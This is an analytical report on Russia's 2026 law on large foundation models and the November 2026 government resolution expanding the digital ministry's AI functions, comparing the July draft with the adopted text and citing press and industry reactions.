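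Chernovol notes that authors whose work is openly available have no right to forbid its use, to be told about it or to have it removed from the training data, whereas the European Union lets them opt out. Nikolai Zhuravlev, a deputy speaker of the Federation Council, suggested returning to the subject at the next stage of regulation. The permission to train on such work also has limits that the press did not always mention. It applies only to models with sovereign or national status, and it does not override the law on personal data, so a developer who collects public posts still needs a legal basis for processing the personal details in them.

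The strongest advantage could be a guaranteed market, because the government may name cases in which organisations can use only sovereign models, or only sovereign and national ones. This power is also the main way the law could favour sovereign models over national ones, since the published accounts of the support measures do not rank the two. According to Thotahewage and Tarasenko, the bill's explanatory note focused on state information systems, but the power itself is wider. They also stress that the law does not prohibit foreign models. A Russian company may keep using ChatGPT or Gemini unless the government has reserved that kind of use for sovereign or national models, though separate rules on sending personal data abroad may still apply.

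### Labelling and the duties of developers

Labelling is voluntary for people who make AI content. The rule covers audio and visual material made with a large foundation model, but not text. Companies that offer such a model must let users add a warning to the files it produces, in a format that the company and the user agree on. Large online platforms must let people add a warning when they post.

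A platform is large enough if more than 500,000 users in Russia visit it in a day. According to Pepeliaev Group, it must also let users create personal pages and share information, carry content in Russian or another language of Russia's peoples, and allow advertising aimed at Russian consumers. These conditions describe social networks and video sites, and would leave out most company websites, even popular ones.

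Artem Sheikin, a senator who supported the law, argues in *Новый закон создаёт понятные правила для развития ИИ* (2026) that leaving out automatic labelling keeps the system flexible and spares users and platforms an unnecessary burden. Chernovol replies, in effect, that the rule gives no protection against deepfakes, false news or fraud. Chernovol is more convincing here, because a person who makes a fake video to deceive has no reason to label it, and the law does not require a label. The rule may still help honest users, and platforms are free to require labels in their own terms.

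Companies that offer a large foundation model must also tell users who owns the rights to its output and on what terms they may use and keep it. But the law does not settle when copyright protects AI output or who its author is. In Chernovol's view, that leaves the developer to decide who owns the output.

Safety duties apply only to developers of sovereign and national models. They must take organisational and technical measures to keep the model secure, and set rules for its operation, updating and withdrawal. They must also keep documents that describe its main parameters and limits in enough detail to assess its safety. A developer can be a company or an individual entrepreneur, and the term includes anyone who modifies an existing model. A Russian firm that retrains a Chinese model is therefore legally a developer, but has none of these duties unless it seeks national status for the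 model. The duties are in effect a condition of state support, and do not apply to foreign models, or to Russian models whose owners never apply for the status, however many people use them.

### Exceptions for defence, security and policing

The law allows other federal laws and presidential acts to set special rules for how the army and the security services develop and use large foundation models, rather than simply exempting them. Агентство «Москва» lists the purposes in full. They are national defence and state security; "operational-search activity", the Russian term for surveillance, undercover work and similar police methods; public order, the protection of property, public safety and road safety; measures against terrorism, extremism, money laundering and the financing of weapons of mass destruction; and emergencies, diplomacy and consular work.

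The last item, public administration, is by far the widest, and it is the field in which Mintsifry wanted a single approach to AI. If the president used the exception for a particular department or service, the ministry's general rules might no longer apply there. He would not need the cabinet's agreement. Nothing in the law suggests that the general rules stop applying before someone issues special ones.

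### Who received which powers

The president's one specific task in ordinary AI policy under the law is to approve the National Strategy for the Development of AI. Putin already did this by decree, so the law writes an existing practice into statute.

The law gives the most important powers to the government as a whole. According to Firm.One's summary, the government coordinates federal executive bodies' work on large foundation models, chooses state support measures, decides where only Russian models may be used and sets the procedure for access to state data. It will also set out how officials check that a model complies with the law and traditional values, and how they grant and record its status. Nearly every decision that could bring a developer money or customers therefore requires a cabinet act.

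Mintsifry has a more modest role. It analyses the development of large foundation models, works on improving the legal rules, gives state bodies methodological support and devises incentives for developing and using the models. In Russian administration, methodological support usually means guidance, template documents and explanations. None of these functions allows the ministry to license a model, fine a developer or give an order to another ministry.

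Such a list can understate a ministry's influence. Cabinet resolutions normally begin as a ministry's draft, and whoever writes the draft chooses the criteria that others must then argue against. Under the law, the government decides how a model qualifies as sovereign, but Mintsifry would be the natural choice to draft those rules. The health or energy ministry could object to a clause but might not have the staff or mandate to propose a whole alternative.

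The law also covers the powers of other federal bodies, state corporations and the Bank of Russia, but the State Duma's announcement does not list what each may do. It makes sense to treat the central bank separately because it regulates banks and insurers independently of the government, so a cabinet resolution is poorly suited to directing how it supervises their use of AI. The central bank also supervises Sberbank, which develops GigaChat.

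Агентство «Москва» described Mintsifry as the authorised body for AI under the law, while sl.legal wrote that a draft government resolution would make it the main regulator. Both can be true, because Russian federal laws usually identify a ministry by its field rather than by name, and the government then adds the matching functions to the ministry's statute. In July 2026 that statute, Resolution No. 418, did not contain these functions, and the draft resolution, which proposed twenty, was meant to add them.

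### Light regulation or an unfinished law

Senators raised the main objection before the law was signed. Andrei Klishas, who chairs the Federation Council's committee on constitutional legislation, asked Deputy Prime Minister Grigorenko how the government would avoid creating excessive administrative barriers in the rules still to come. Grigorenko answered that it would move in small steps to avoid doing harm, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. "First the technology is born, then the rules," he said. He also presented Russian models as a matter of sovereignty, because countries as well as companies now compete in AI and many foreign models restrict access to their services.

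There is a fair case for this approach, since a framework lets the government correct a technical rule without going back to parliament. The drafters also removed the ban on cross-border AI and the long list of duties, and most companies that only use AI have gained no new obligations. Sheikin argues that overly strict rules could slow development, but that having none would raise the risks for citizens, business and the state. Another senator, Ivan Abramov, asked whether models that recognise, forecast or analyse, which industry and medicine already use, would get any help. Grigorenko replied that the law focused first on large foundation models, but that the support measures under discussion would be available to Russian developers more generally.

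The weakness of his answer to Klishas is that it depends on what the government does later. A law with few prohibitions can still create heavy barriers if the cabinet reserves many sectors for approved models and makes approval slow. Chernovol is particularly worried about the values test. Developers cannot tell in advance whether a model will pass because there are no criteria yet, and he warns that officials could abuse such wide discretion, including through corruption. He also expects the data-centre requirement to be expensive, and cites a finding that 58% of large and medium-sized companies already see high costs as an obstacle to adopting AI.

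Firm.One sees a different risk for companies that succeed. Few firms can afford the computing power, electricity and data that a large model needs, so the competition authority might find the leading developers dominant in their market, especially if the state subsidises them and reserves customers for them. The law would then ban them from abusing that position, which can include refusing rivals access to data without good reason. Firm.One also argues that a separate draft amendment, which would make AI a strategic activity for the purposes of foreign investment, is worded so loosely that foreign investors might need government approval to buy into a business that merely uses AI in its products.

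sl.legal and Sheikin differ less on liability than they first appear to. sl.legal writes that those who break the law will be liable, but that the authorities have not yet introduced specific measures or penalties. Sheikin says that liability will follow from general legislation. He is right that Russian civil law gives an injured person some claim, but applying it is difficult. If a chatbot's advice injures someone, the developer, the company that offered the service and the user might each blame another, and the law has no rule for dividing responsibility among them. The March draft tried to provide such a rule.

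User safety is the larger gap. The Gaidar Institute observes that the law adopts a risk-based approach in principle but contains no levels of risk and no general rules for assessing or managing it. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses and sets stricter requirements for others, such as screening job applicants, because of their effects on people. The Russian law's coverage depends on a model's size and origin, so it excludes a small program that wrongly refuses thousands of loans but includes a very large model that writes advertising slogans. That is reasonable for an industrial policy, which the law mainly is, but it protects the public poorly.

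In October 2026 experts published a draft law on the safe use of AI systems, which is one possible way to fill this gap. It covers AI systems in general, so it could in principle apply to the specialised programs that the July law leaves out. The draft has no official status and creates no duties. Under the Russian constitution, only the president, the government, members of parliament, regional legislatures and, within their own fields, the highest courts can introduce a bill in the Duma, so the experts would need one of them to sponsor it.

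## The ministry's draft of July 2026 with twenty new functions

On 3 July 2026, five days before the State Duma's final vote on the AI law, Mintsifry published a draft government resolution that would add twenty AI functions to its statute (Resolution No. 418). According to Antipov, the resolution was due to take effect on 1 September. The AI law's general organisational provisions took effect that day.

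The draft appeared on the federal portal for draft legal acts, where departments post texts so that companies and the public can comment. A draft of this kind must normally also go to the ministries it affects and to the Justice Ministry before the government considers it. The published text therefore reflected what Mintsifry wanted in July, but other ministries had not necessarily agreed to it.

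### Taking part in policy or being responsible for it

News reports disagreed about the most important function. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, which had spoken to the ministry's press office, wrote that Mintsifry would "participate" in making AI policy and regulating the field. Sostav's *Минцифры может стать главным регулятором искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026), which relied on the ministry's comments to TASS, described the function the same way. But iXBT.com's *Искусственный интеллект в России будет регулировать Минцифры* (2026) reported that Mintsifry would become the federal body responsible for making and carrying out AI policy and for preparing the rules.

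A ministry can make binding rules only in the fields that its statute gives it. One that only takes part in policy can draft rules, but another body has to adopt them. Mintsifry's list already included information technology, so it could have argued that this covered AI, but other ministries could have disagreed. If the government added AI to the list by name, Mintsifry could issue its own binding orders on AI wherever a law, decree or government resolution left the details to it.

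iXBT.com took its account from a Telegram news channel, which is a weak source. However, its wording is very close to the standard formula in ministry statutes, so the channel may well have copied it from the draft. Antipov also writes that the ministry would be able to develop rules for the AI market and prepare both laws and lower-level acts. The ministry probably did want AI to become one of its own fields, and its press office described this modestly.

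### What the functions covered

The press described the functions by area and did not list all twenty. Antipov and Rossiyskaya Gazeta together mention about fifteen separate tasks. The wording of these tasks, and the usual limits on a Russian ministry, give a fair idea of how far each one would bind anyone outside the ministry.

| Area | What Mintsifry would do | Likely effect on others |
|---|---|---|
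| Policy and rules | Prepare laws and lower-level acts on AI | Binding once adopted |
| Other bodies' drafts | Clear drafts that touch on AI | Other departments must seek its agreement |
| State data | Regulate access to government data for training models | Binding on developers and data holders if set out in rules |
| Adoption | Coordinate the use of AI in government and key industries, and set priority areas | Uncertain without support from a deputy prime minister |
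| Regions | Review regional digital transformation programmes | Uncertain, as a review may or may not require approval |
| Developers | Work on tax breaks, grants and support for large foundation models | Mostly proposals |
| Data centres | Promote their development | Mostly proposals |
| GosTech | Provide AI tools to the platform's users | A task for the ministry itself |
| Public-sector bodies | Write recommendations on introducing AI | Advisory |
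| Evaluation | Propose ways to assess how effective AI is | Advisory |
| Staff and education | Support training and help review education standards | Advisory on standards |
| Foreign relations | Develop international cooperation on AI | None directly |

The right to clear other departments' drafts would probably have changed relations between ministries the most. Departments already had to send Mintsifry their drafts on AI as a technical step, but clearance (*soglasovanie*) would have required them to ask for its formal agreement. Under the government's usual procedure, a department that cannot get agreement on a draft government act can still submit it with a record of the dispute, and more senior officials then decide. Mintsifry could therefore have delayed a text and forced a decision higher up, but it would not have had an absolute veto.

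The Transport Ministry would need Mintsifry's agreement on safety rules for driverless lorries if the clearance function used the July law's broad definition of AI. That definition includes the software that steers a lorry, although the law regulates only large foundation models. Mintsifry could usefully check that the terms matched those in other AI rules, but it would be less qualified to judge how quickly a lorry should brake.

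Most of the functions were this broad. The draft mentions large foundation models in connection with support for developers, but according to press accounts, the functions for policy, clearance and adoption cover AI in general. Mintsifry was therefore asking for responsibility over a much wider field than parliament was about to regulate.

Access to state data would have mattered most to developers. Much of the useful data belongs to bodies outside Mintsifry, such as the tax service, which is under the Finance Ministry. Someone has to decide who may apply for the records, how to remove personal details and what developers may do with models trained on the data. Mintsifry would most likely have drafted these terms for the government, since it had gained the technical knowledge by running the state's data platform.

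The ministry's role in coordinating adoption would have been weaker, because it still could not give orders to other ministries. The draft also included choosing priority areas among the ministry's functions, which the AI subcommission was already doing. The two roles are compatible if Mintsifry prepares the list and the subcommission approves it, which is probably how it would have worked.

The proposed support for developers would have been less generous than it sounds. Adding tax breaks to Mintsifry's statute would not have lowered any company's tax bill, because tax breaks require a change to the Tax Code, which only parliament can make. The Finance Ministry also usually has strong views on them. Grants need money in the federal budget. Mintsifry could design both and argue for them, and it already had some money to distribute as the leader of the federal project "Artificial Intelligence".

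Data centres likewise depend on land and electricity that the ministry does not control. The ministry has more authority over its own infrastructure. It approved requirements for data centres that serve the state's cloud platform on the same day it published the draft, according to a headline in Rossiyskaya Gazeta.

Providing AI through GosTech could have had a large effect on which AI models agencies use. An agency building its service on GosTech would have found it easier to choose a model already available there than to buy and test a different one. A developer whose model was on the platform could have gained many agencies as customers without any rule requiring them to use it.

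This also creates a possible conflict of interest, because Mintsifry would supply AI tools to agencies, help choose which developers receive support and draft the rules for all of them. A company that failed to get its model onto GosTech might reasonably wonder whether the ministry could judge it fairly. Cabinet approval of major rules offers some protection, but the ministry would still write the first version.

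In education, Mintsifry would only have joined the review of standards, for which the science ministry was responsible. More bodies were involved in international cooperation. The presidential commission had discussed it in May, and the economy ministry claimed a role in scientific cooperation on AI.

### Two departments instead of one

Mintsifry was also reorganizing. One department had handled big data and both the development and adoption of AI. According to Antipov, RBC reported that two departments would replace it. The department for the development of AI and information technology would work on the technology, and the department for the adoption of AI services and digital platforms would introduce finished products in the public sector.

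The division makes sense because the two jobs require different skills. Supporting a company that trains a large model involves chips, data and research, while getting a regional office to use a finished program involves budgets, old software and staff who may not want it. The reorganisation suggests that Mintsifry expected to do much of the adoption work itself, rather than only advise other ministries.

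### The cost estimate

Russian departments must assess how certain drafts could affect business before the government adopts them. According to the papers with the July draft, regulation could affect almost 28,000 companies and sole traders in software development and information technology. This figure excludes micro-businesses, which in Russia generally have no more than 15 employees. The papers give a possible cost to business of 300 million to 3 billion roubles over six years, or about $3.6 million to $36 million at the exchange rate of November 2026.

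Spread across 28,000 businesses, these sums average about 10,700 to 107,000 roubles each over the whole period, or roughly 1,800 to 18,000 roubles a year. Even the higher annual figure, about $216, would be a minor expense for most software companies.

But the average is a very poor guide to the cost for any particular company. The draft contained no requirements for companies, and the papers themselves called the calculation hypothetical, as Antipov notes. Sostav also reports that the draft only divided powers between federal bodies and created a basis for later regulation. Its direct cost to a software company would therefore have been close to zero. Any real cost would come from rules that Mintsifry or the government wrote later. Nobody could price those rules in July, so the upper estimate was ten times the lower one.

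The planned start date also fits a draft without new duties. Under a 2020 law, new mandatory requirements for business normally take effect on 1 March or 1 September, at least 90 days after official publication. 1 September was only 60 days after 3 July, and the draft still had to go through consultation. If it had imposed duties on companies, it would probably have had to wait until March 2027.

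Later costs would also be very uneven. Most of the 28,000 businesses do not train large models, and many may write accounting software or maintain websites. If later rules cost 28 large developers 107 million roubles each and the other businesses nothing, the average would still be about 107,000 roubles, although no company would pay close to that amount.

The count also leaves out very small AI startups, which are often the companies least able to afford a lawyer. Because it is based on the software and IT industry, it probably misses many banks, hospitals and factories that use AI. The estimate gives critics little reason to call the draft expensive, but future AI rules could still be expensive.

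### The ministry's case

Mintsifry argued that Russia had no systematic rules for AI, that the rights and duties of the people and companies involved were unclear, and that support for developers was weak. Its press office told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that the new functions would create a single approach to developing and introducing AI in public administration and bring existing documents into line with legislation.

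The history of Russian AI policy supports much of this. Since 2020 the government had told each ministry to apply the same general concept in its own field, which had produced little binding law. A company that sold one AI assistant to schools, clinics and railways could face three sets of officials with different ideas about what AI was and how to test it. If one ministry saw every draft, it could at least insist on the same definitions. Companies would also know whom to ask when two rules conflicted, and the government could hold that ministry responsible if the rules were not written.

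Mintsifry also had a strong legal reason to seek an amendment to its statute, since its right to carry out its tasks under the AI bill would otherwise have been open to challenge. The press office's reference to existing legislation on 3 July was slightly premature because the AI bill was not yet law, but it made sense to prepare the amendment early.

The argument that rights and duties are unclear is a weaker reason for this draft. A list of functions establishes which ministry may write a rule, but not who is liable when, for example, an AI system in a hospital makes a mistake. The liability provisions had recently been removed from the AI law, so Mintsifry would have needed another law to settle that question.

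A single approach can also suit some industries poorly. A rule that works for a chatbot on a government website may be too loose for a program that controls a power station and too strict for one that sorts letters. Mintsifry's plan made the most sense for common definitions, data access and technical standards. Deciding how much risk is acceptable in medicine or transport would still have required the ministries that know those fields.

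### The August dispute over online marketplaces

By late August the discussion had moved from administrative matters to public safety. CNews' *Россиян спасут от опасного ИИ Ozon и Wildberries* (2026) reported that Mintsifry planned to become the single centre for work on safe AI and had prepared a government resolution for this. In its papers, the ministry acknowledged that Russia had to develop AI to avoid falling behind, but warned that AI could endanger people's lives and health if the state did not control it. It listed developers, owners of AI services and operators as possible sources of danger, and described marketplaces as the largest operators. Ozon and Wildberries are Russia's largest online marketplaces.

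This was probably the July draft at a later stage of its impact assessment. CNews put the preliminary cost at almost 3 billion roubles, close to the top of the July estimate, and the aim of creating a single centre also matches. But the emphasis on dangerous AI was new, and the July reports did not mention marketplaces. Mintsifry may have expanded the supporting papers during the consultation, or CNews may have focused on a part that earlier reports had not covered.

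According to CNews, business lobbyists tried at the last moment to remove marketplaces from the list of covered businesses, arguing that their costs would rise. Mintsifry refused. The experts in the article sided with the ministry and argued that ordinary people experienced the harmful effects of AI mainly when shopping online.

The lobbyists' argument about cost was weak if the text still contained no duties for companies, but they may have been thinking further ahead. A ministry that has named marketplaces as a source of risk in official papers can more easily propose rules for them later, and companies usually find it easier to influence a draft list than to escape a rule in force.

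Marketplaces also had a particular reason to worry about a broad mandate for Mintsifry. They use AI to rank products, recommend purchases and detect fraud. Most of these systems are specialised, so the AI law does not cover them, but a ministry with general responsibility for AI could still propose rules for them. The July draft therefore threatened marketplaces more than the law did, even though it imposed nothing on them directly.

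The experts were probably right that many Russians encounter AI most often when they shop online, but online shops would be an odd place to start if Mintsifry wanted to protect people's lives and health, as its papers suggested. A bad product recommendation may waste a few hundred roubles, while a wrong medical result or an unfair refusal of a loan can change someone's life. Fraud and manipulative pricing are better reasons for regulating marketplaces, and existing consumer law already deals with some of that.

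The ministry had a good reason to refuse the exemption. The July law had left most AI services without safety duties, and exempting the largest companies that use AI on consumers before anyone had studied the risks would have made that gap harder to close.

### From the missed start date to November

The government did not adopt the draft in time for 1 September, so Mintsifry was still preparing the detailed rules under its old statute. The delay did little immediate harm to companies, because most of the AI law's practical provisions would not take effect for another six months.

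The reason for the delay is unclear. Two months was little time for consultation, an impact assessment and agreement with other ministries, particularly on a text that would give one ministry a say over the others' drafts. The argument over marketplaces was still going on a week before the planned start. In October, Chernyshenko took over the government's AI bodies from Grigorenko, which may have slowed the work further.

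CNews wrote that the draft sent to the cabinet in November would have Mintsifry coordinate all measures to introduce AI. Neither CNews nor Kommersant's *Правительство рассмотрит расширение полномочий Минцифры по координации ИИ* (2026) described this text as the July draft. It was most likely a revised version of that draft, because the July functions had included coordination and the ministry still needed to bring its statute into line with the AI law. ComNews reported a week later that the government had expanded the ministry's powers.

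## The November 2026 decision and what it gave the ministry

Dmitry Grigorenko, the deputy prime minister who oversaw Mintsifry, left the government less than two weeks before the cabinet was due to discuss the draft on the ministry's powers. Putin's decrees appointing new cabinet members came out on 22 October 2026, and Mishustin called them together a few hours later. He also invited departing colleagues, and praised Grigorenko and two others as professionals of the highest class, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Кабинет министров провел первое заседание в обновленном составе* (2026).

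### From Grigorenko to Chernyshenko

Grigorenko kept no part of the AI portfolio. The same Rossiyskaya Gazeta report linked to news that he was in line to become a deputy chairman of Sberbank's management board. He had headed the AI subcommission, whose tasks include writing criteria for Russian models. Sberbank develops GigaChat and wants it to meet those criteria. If he takes the job, the bank will have an executive who is unusually familiar with the officials who write them.

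On 30 October the government announced how the deputy prime ministers would divide the work. Dmitry Chernyshenko became responsible for digital development and for state policy on introducing, developing and using AI, according to ПРАЙМ's *Вице-премьер Чернышенко будет отвечать за цифровое развитие* (2026). He oversees Mintsifry and Roskomnadzor, the agency that supervises the media and the internet and can block websites. He also coordinates the non-profit Digital Economy. Life.ru and Vesti reported that he had replaced Grigorenko as head of the AI subcommission and co-chair of the presidential commission.

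Chernyshenko regained the portfolio he had lost in 2024, so he knows the federal AI project from before Mintsifry ran it.

Chernyshenko's new portfolio differs from Grigorenko's in ways that could matter for AI. As listed by ПРАЙМ, it includes the digital transformation of public administration, but not inspection and enforcement in that field or leadership of the Government Staff, which Grigorenko had headed. Without that post, Chernyshenko may have to rely more on formal decisions by the presidium of the digital development commission.

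His other work includes national projects on tourism and on young people and children. He also gained responsibility for creating demand for Russian civilian electronics through long-term orders. Russian AI developers lack domestic chips, so it may help that the same person oversees AI policy and some of the orders that could pay for such chips.

On 18 November Mishustin approved the overseers of several national projects. He confirmed Chernyshenko as curator of the data economy project, which includes AI, online public services, Russian software, internet infrastructure, cybersecurity and training, according to Life.ru's *От искусственного интеллекта до беспилотников* (2026). Life.ru receives funding from Mintsifry, but that is unlikely to matter here because the government had already announced the appointment in October.

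Life.ru names the officials who will run individual parts of the transport project, including ports and airfields, but it names nobody below Chernyshenko for the AI project. Grigory Borisenko managed that project in early 2025, and it is unclear whether he still does. Another deputy prime minister, Andrei Nikitin, received the project on drones, including the development of their technology. Much of that technology is AI, so responsibility for AI is still divided even among the deputy prime ministers.

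### The ministry's AI departments

Mintsifry was reorganizing at about the same time. The plan Antipov described in July had one department for developing AI and another for introducing it in the public sector. According to CNews, however, the newspaper *Vedomosti* reported at the end of October that the ministry had set up a separate department for AI development.

These reports do not necessarily conflict, because the July article described a plan and the October one a step the ministry had already taken. The October department also has nearly the same name as the first of the two planned departments. Most likely, Mintsifry carried out at least part of the plan, and the department for adoption either existed under a name that did not mention AI first or was still to come. The ministry may instead have dropped the second department. CNews mentions the new department in a single sentence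 and does not say what happened to the rest of the plan.

The answer matters because the ministry's new tasks in November included guidance for state bodies that use AI, and that work would suit the second department better than the first.

### The cabinet's agenda for 3 November

The government's press service announced that the cabinet would consider the amendment to the ministry's statute on Tuesday 3 November. According to Interfax's *Правительство рассмотрит вопрос о наделении Минцифры координацией внедрения ИИ* (2026), the amendment would add coordinating the adoption of AI to the ministry's functions. The agenda also included repairs to flood-damaged roads in Dagestan and Chechnya and a subsidy connected with cheap mortgages for IT workers.

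Kommersant and CNews both wrote of "detailed" coordination and credited Interfax, but the word does not appear in Interfax's own report. They may have taken it from the press service's announcement or from another version of the Interfax report. The phrase is a poor guide to the powers Mintsifry would get, because "detailed coordination" is not a standard term in ministry statutes and none of the three outlets explained what it would allow the ministry to do.

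CNews identified the draft on the agenda as the one it had described in August, during the dispute over online marketplaces. Under that draft, all federal bills, all draft acts of the president and the government, and other documents would pass through the ministry. The experts CNews consulted in August had mixed feelings about the ministry's stronger role and called it an enormous task.

All three reports came out on the morning of the meeting or the night before, so they could not include the result. No public account of the discussion has emerged. The next news came on 10 November, when ComNews reported that the government had issued Resolution No. 1461, amending Resolution No. 418.

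ComNews does not give the date Mishustin signed the resolution or mention the meeting of 3 November. If the cabinet approved the text at that meeting, he must have signed it between 3 and 10 November. Government acts on the status of federal bodies normally take effect seven days after official publication, so the new functions were probably in force by 18 November, unless the resolution sets a different date.

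### What the resolution gives the ministry

The reported functions all concern large foundation models, and none covers AI as a whole.

The first function is to analyse how these models are developing. According to ComNews, this includes working out measures to improve the legal rules on creating, introducing and using them. Mintsifry can therefore identify gaps in the rules and propose ways to fill them. When a Russian ministry can make binding rules, its statute usually refers to "state policy and normative legal regulation" in a named field, but ComNews reports no such wording for AI. As described, the function allows the ministry to prepare rules for another body to adopt.

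The ministry can still issue orders on AI where a law or government resolution requires it to. It would rely on that requirement, because the new function is probably too weak a basis for a binding order.

The second function is methodological support for state bodies and local authorities that develop, introduce or use large foundation models. Its stated purpose is to make state and municipal administration more effective. For example, if a city administration wanted a model to draft replies to residents' letters, the ministry could give it a sample specification for the purchase, a set of test letters and advice on when an official must read a reply before it goes out.

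Public hospitals may have no direct claim to the support, because under Russian law they are institutions that an authority owns, not state bodies or local authorities. The health ministry and regional health departments can, however, receive Mintsifry's guidance and pass it on to them.

The third function is to work out incentives for developing, introducing and using these models. Mintsifry had started on this before the resolution. In October, Kommersant reported that the ministry was planning cheap loans and grants for pilot tests of AI products, worth up to 10 billion roubles (about $120 million) a year in total. The resolution gives such plans a basis in the ministry's statute but does not fund them.

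These functions closely follow the tasks that the AI law sets for the responsible ministry, so the press office accurately described the reported text when it told ComNews that the amendment brings the statute into line with the law. The same description would have been incomplete for the July draft, which went well beyond the law.

### How the text compares with the July draft

The July draft contained twenty functions. ComNews reports three in the adopted text, or four if one counts proposals for regulation separately. ComNews paraphrases the text, so "apparently dropped" in the table means that its account does not mention the function. The official text could still include it.

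| Subject | July draft | Resolution No. 1461, as reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and rules | Take part in AI policy and prepare laws and lower-level acts | Propose better legal rules for large foundation models | Narrowed |
| Guidance | Recommend how public-sector bodies should introduce AI | Support state and local bodies that work with large foundation models | Narrowed |
| Support for developers | Work on tax breaks, grants and help for large foundation models | Work out incentives for developing, introducing and using large foundation models | Kept for these models |
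| Analysis of models | No separate function in press accounts | Analyse how large foundation models are developing | Added |
| Coordination of adoption | Coordinate AI in government and key industries, and choose priority areas | No mention | Apparently dropped |
| Other bodies' drafts | Clear drafts that touch on AI | No mention | Apparently dropped |
| State data | Regulate access to government data for training | No mention | Apparently dropped |
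| Evaluation | Propose ways to assess how effective AI is | No separate mention | Apparently dropped |
| Regions | Review regional digital transformation programmes | No mention | Apparently dropped |
| GosTech | Give the platform's users AI tools | No mention | Apparently dropped |
| Data centres | Promote their development | No mention | Apparently dropped |
| Staff and education | Support training and help review standards | No mention | Apparently dropped |
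| Foreign relations | Develop international cooperation on AI | No mention | Apparently dropped |

Judging by the published accounts, the resolution left out two proposed functions, coordinating AI adoption and clearing other ministries' drafts. These would have changed Mintsifry's relations with the rest of the government the most. Both had also been prominent in earlier coverage. Rossiyskaya Gazeta put coordination near the top of its list in July, and the Krasnoyarsk news site Newslab.ru singled out clearance in *Минцифры станет главным регулятором искусственного интеллекта в России*. A trade publication such as ComNews would probably have reported either function if it had found it in the resolution.

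A second, weaker reason to think ComNews' list is complete is that Vyacheslav Degtyarev of the technology company K2 Integration named the same tasks when he described the resolution to ComNews: analysis, proposals for regulation, guidance and incentives. He may have read the official text, or he may have relied on a summary from the journalist.

Many of the other losses will change little in practice. Mintsifry already runs GosTech and can offer AI tools there without a separate line in its statute. The AI law lets the government set the terms on which developers use state data, and the government can still ask Mintsifry to write them. Other bodies lead on education standards and scientific cooperation. Data centres need decisions from higher up anyway. On 2 November, for example, Putin obliged private data centres to reserve 10% of their capacity, according to an Interfax headline.

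A more substantial loss is that the ministry has apparently not gained clearance, the right to withhold its agreement to other departments' AI drafts. It should keep its older, weaker right to review those drafts, because Resolution No. 1461, judging by its title, changes only Resolution No. 418.

The clearance described in August would also have been difficult to apply in full, because a government resolution cannot require the president's own staff to get a ministry's consent before he signs a decree. At most it could have covered the presidential acts that ministries draft for him, and the security agencies would have had good reason to object even to that.

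### Whether the cabinet discussed this text

It is unclear whether Resolution No. 1461 is the act that the cabinet considered on 3 November, because the agenda and the reported text differ. That day the press service promised functions for coordinating AI adoption, but a week later the resolution apparently had none.

Both texts amend the ministry's statute, both concern the same subject, and only a week separates them. The government rarely has reason to change one list of functions twice in so short a time, so the two are probably the same act. If so, the press service may have described the item loosely, perhaps using an explanatory note that Mintsifry wrote for a longer version. Or ministers may have removed the disputed functions at the last stage. The cabinet can approve a draft on condition that its drafters revise it, and the prime minister then signs the revised text.

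The government may instead have issued the uncontroversial part, which the AI law required, and kept the amendment on coordination for later. The two texts would then be separate acts, and Mintsifry could still receive the broader role. This is less likely, but the resolution's narrow content makes it plausible. The official text and the meeting papers would settle the question, but ComNews quotes only the resolution's number and title.

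Nobody has publicly explained why the text became so short. Other ministries had an interest in cutting it, since clearance would have slowed their drafts. Online marketplaces had lobbied in August to be left out of it. Chernyshenko had held the portfolio for only four days when the cabinet met, and may not have wanted to begin with a dispute about the powers of ministries he does not oversee. A list copied from a law that parliament had already passed would have been much easier to agree on.

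### How technology companies reacted

ComNews asked three companies about the resolution. All three sell technology that state bodies might buy, so they have a commercial interest in more public spending on AI, but none expected the resolution to change much by itself.

Degtyarev gave the most precise assessment. He develops product solutions at K2 NeuroTech, part of K2 Integration, which builds computer systems for other organisations. He said the resolution sets no new requirements for business and starts no funding programme. He thinks it will affect the whole market, but mainly companies that develop large foundation models and those that install products based on them in the public sector. He expects the main benefit to be clearer demand, because suppliers can plan projects more easily if guidance helps state customers describe what they need and judge what they get.

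Nikita Vekesser, who leads AI products at the software company Orion Soft, also expects the first effect to come from state demand. He said practical change for companies will begin when there are specific support measures and clear rules for adoption. He suggested that agencies and municipalities could use common criteria for quality, safety and running costs, and then copy uses of AI that had already worked elsewhere.

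This is probably the most useful thing the ministry could do with its new function. If one city measures a chatbot by the share of correct answers and another by how many residents stop calling, a third city cannot tell which product is better. A shared set of test questions, with the cost of answering them, would let cities compare products. It would also help small municipalities with no staff who can test a model.

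But common criteria can favour whoever helps to write them. A large supplier can meet a long list of tests more easily than a small one, and requiring earlier public-sector projects would protect companies that already have them. Vekesser and Degtyarev both work for firms that could gain from such criteria. Their argument may still be right, but their employers' interest is a reason to ask how the ministry will choose its advisers.

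Zaur Abutalimov, head of the video surveillance company Ivideon, was more cautious. He said the wider powers could affect the market if they led to measures that made development cheaper and adoption simpler. The effect on developers would depend on who gets computing power and data, how officials select projects, and what happens to a project after its pilot.

The last point matters for the grants that Mintsifry was planning in October. A grant can pay for a three-month trial in a government office, but even if the trial succeeds, the developer won't gain a customer unless the office has money in its own budget to buy the product. Abutalimov's own industry may also gain less than the other two, because programs that recognise faces or vehicles on video are usually specialised systems, and the resolution's functions concern only large general-purpose models.

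ComNews' selection leaves out Yandex and Sberbank, the companies with the most at stake. They develop the best-known Russian models, and incentives or new rules would affect them first. It also quotes no state customers, although the guidance is meant for them.

### What the ministry can do now that it could not do in October

The decision mostly changed the ministry's legal standing. In October Mintsifry could already draft proposals, advise agencies and ask for money, but its statute did not make it responsible for large foundation models. Another ministry, or a lawyer at the Justice Ministry, could question its legal basis for acting.

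Resolution No. 1461 makes Mintsifry responsible for improving the rules on "sovereign" and "national" models, so it now has a formal role when it sends the government a draft rule on how a model gains either status. When it asks the Finance Ministry for staff or money to analyse such models, it can cite a duty the government has given it. This is a real advantage in a bureaucracy, although it is easy to overstate.

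Mintsifry's guidance has also gained some weight, but it remains advice. Russian ministries may not issue binding rules in the form of letters, and a city that ignores recommendations breaks no law. The guidance could become harder to ignore if the AI subcommission turned a recommendation into a criterion, or if the presidium adopted one in a form that binds ministries. Mintsifry could also make following the guidance a condition of grants from the federal project, or use it as a checklist when reviewing state IT projects. The resolution does none of these things, and each would require a separate decision.

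The ministry's position has changed little outside large foundation models. The government has sent parliament a bill on driverless transport, according to a headline on Life.ru, but the new functions give Mintsifry no special say over it.

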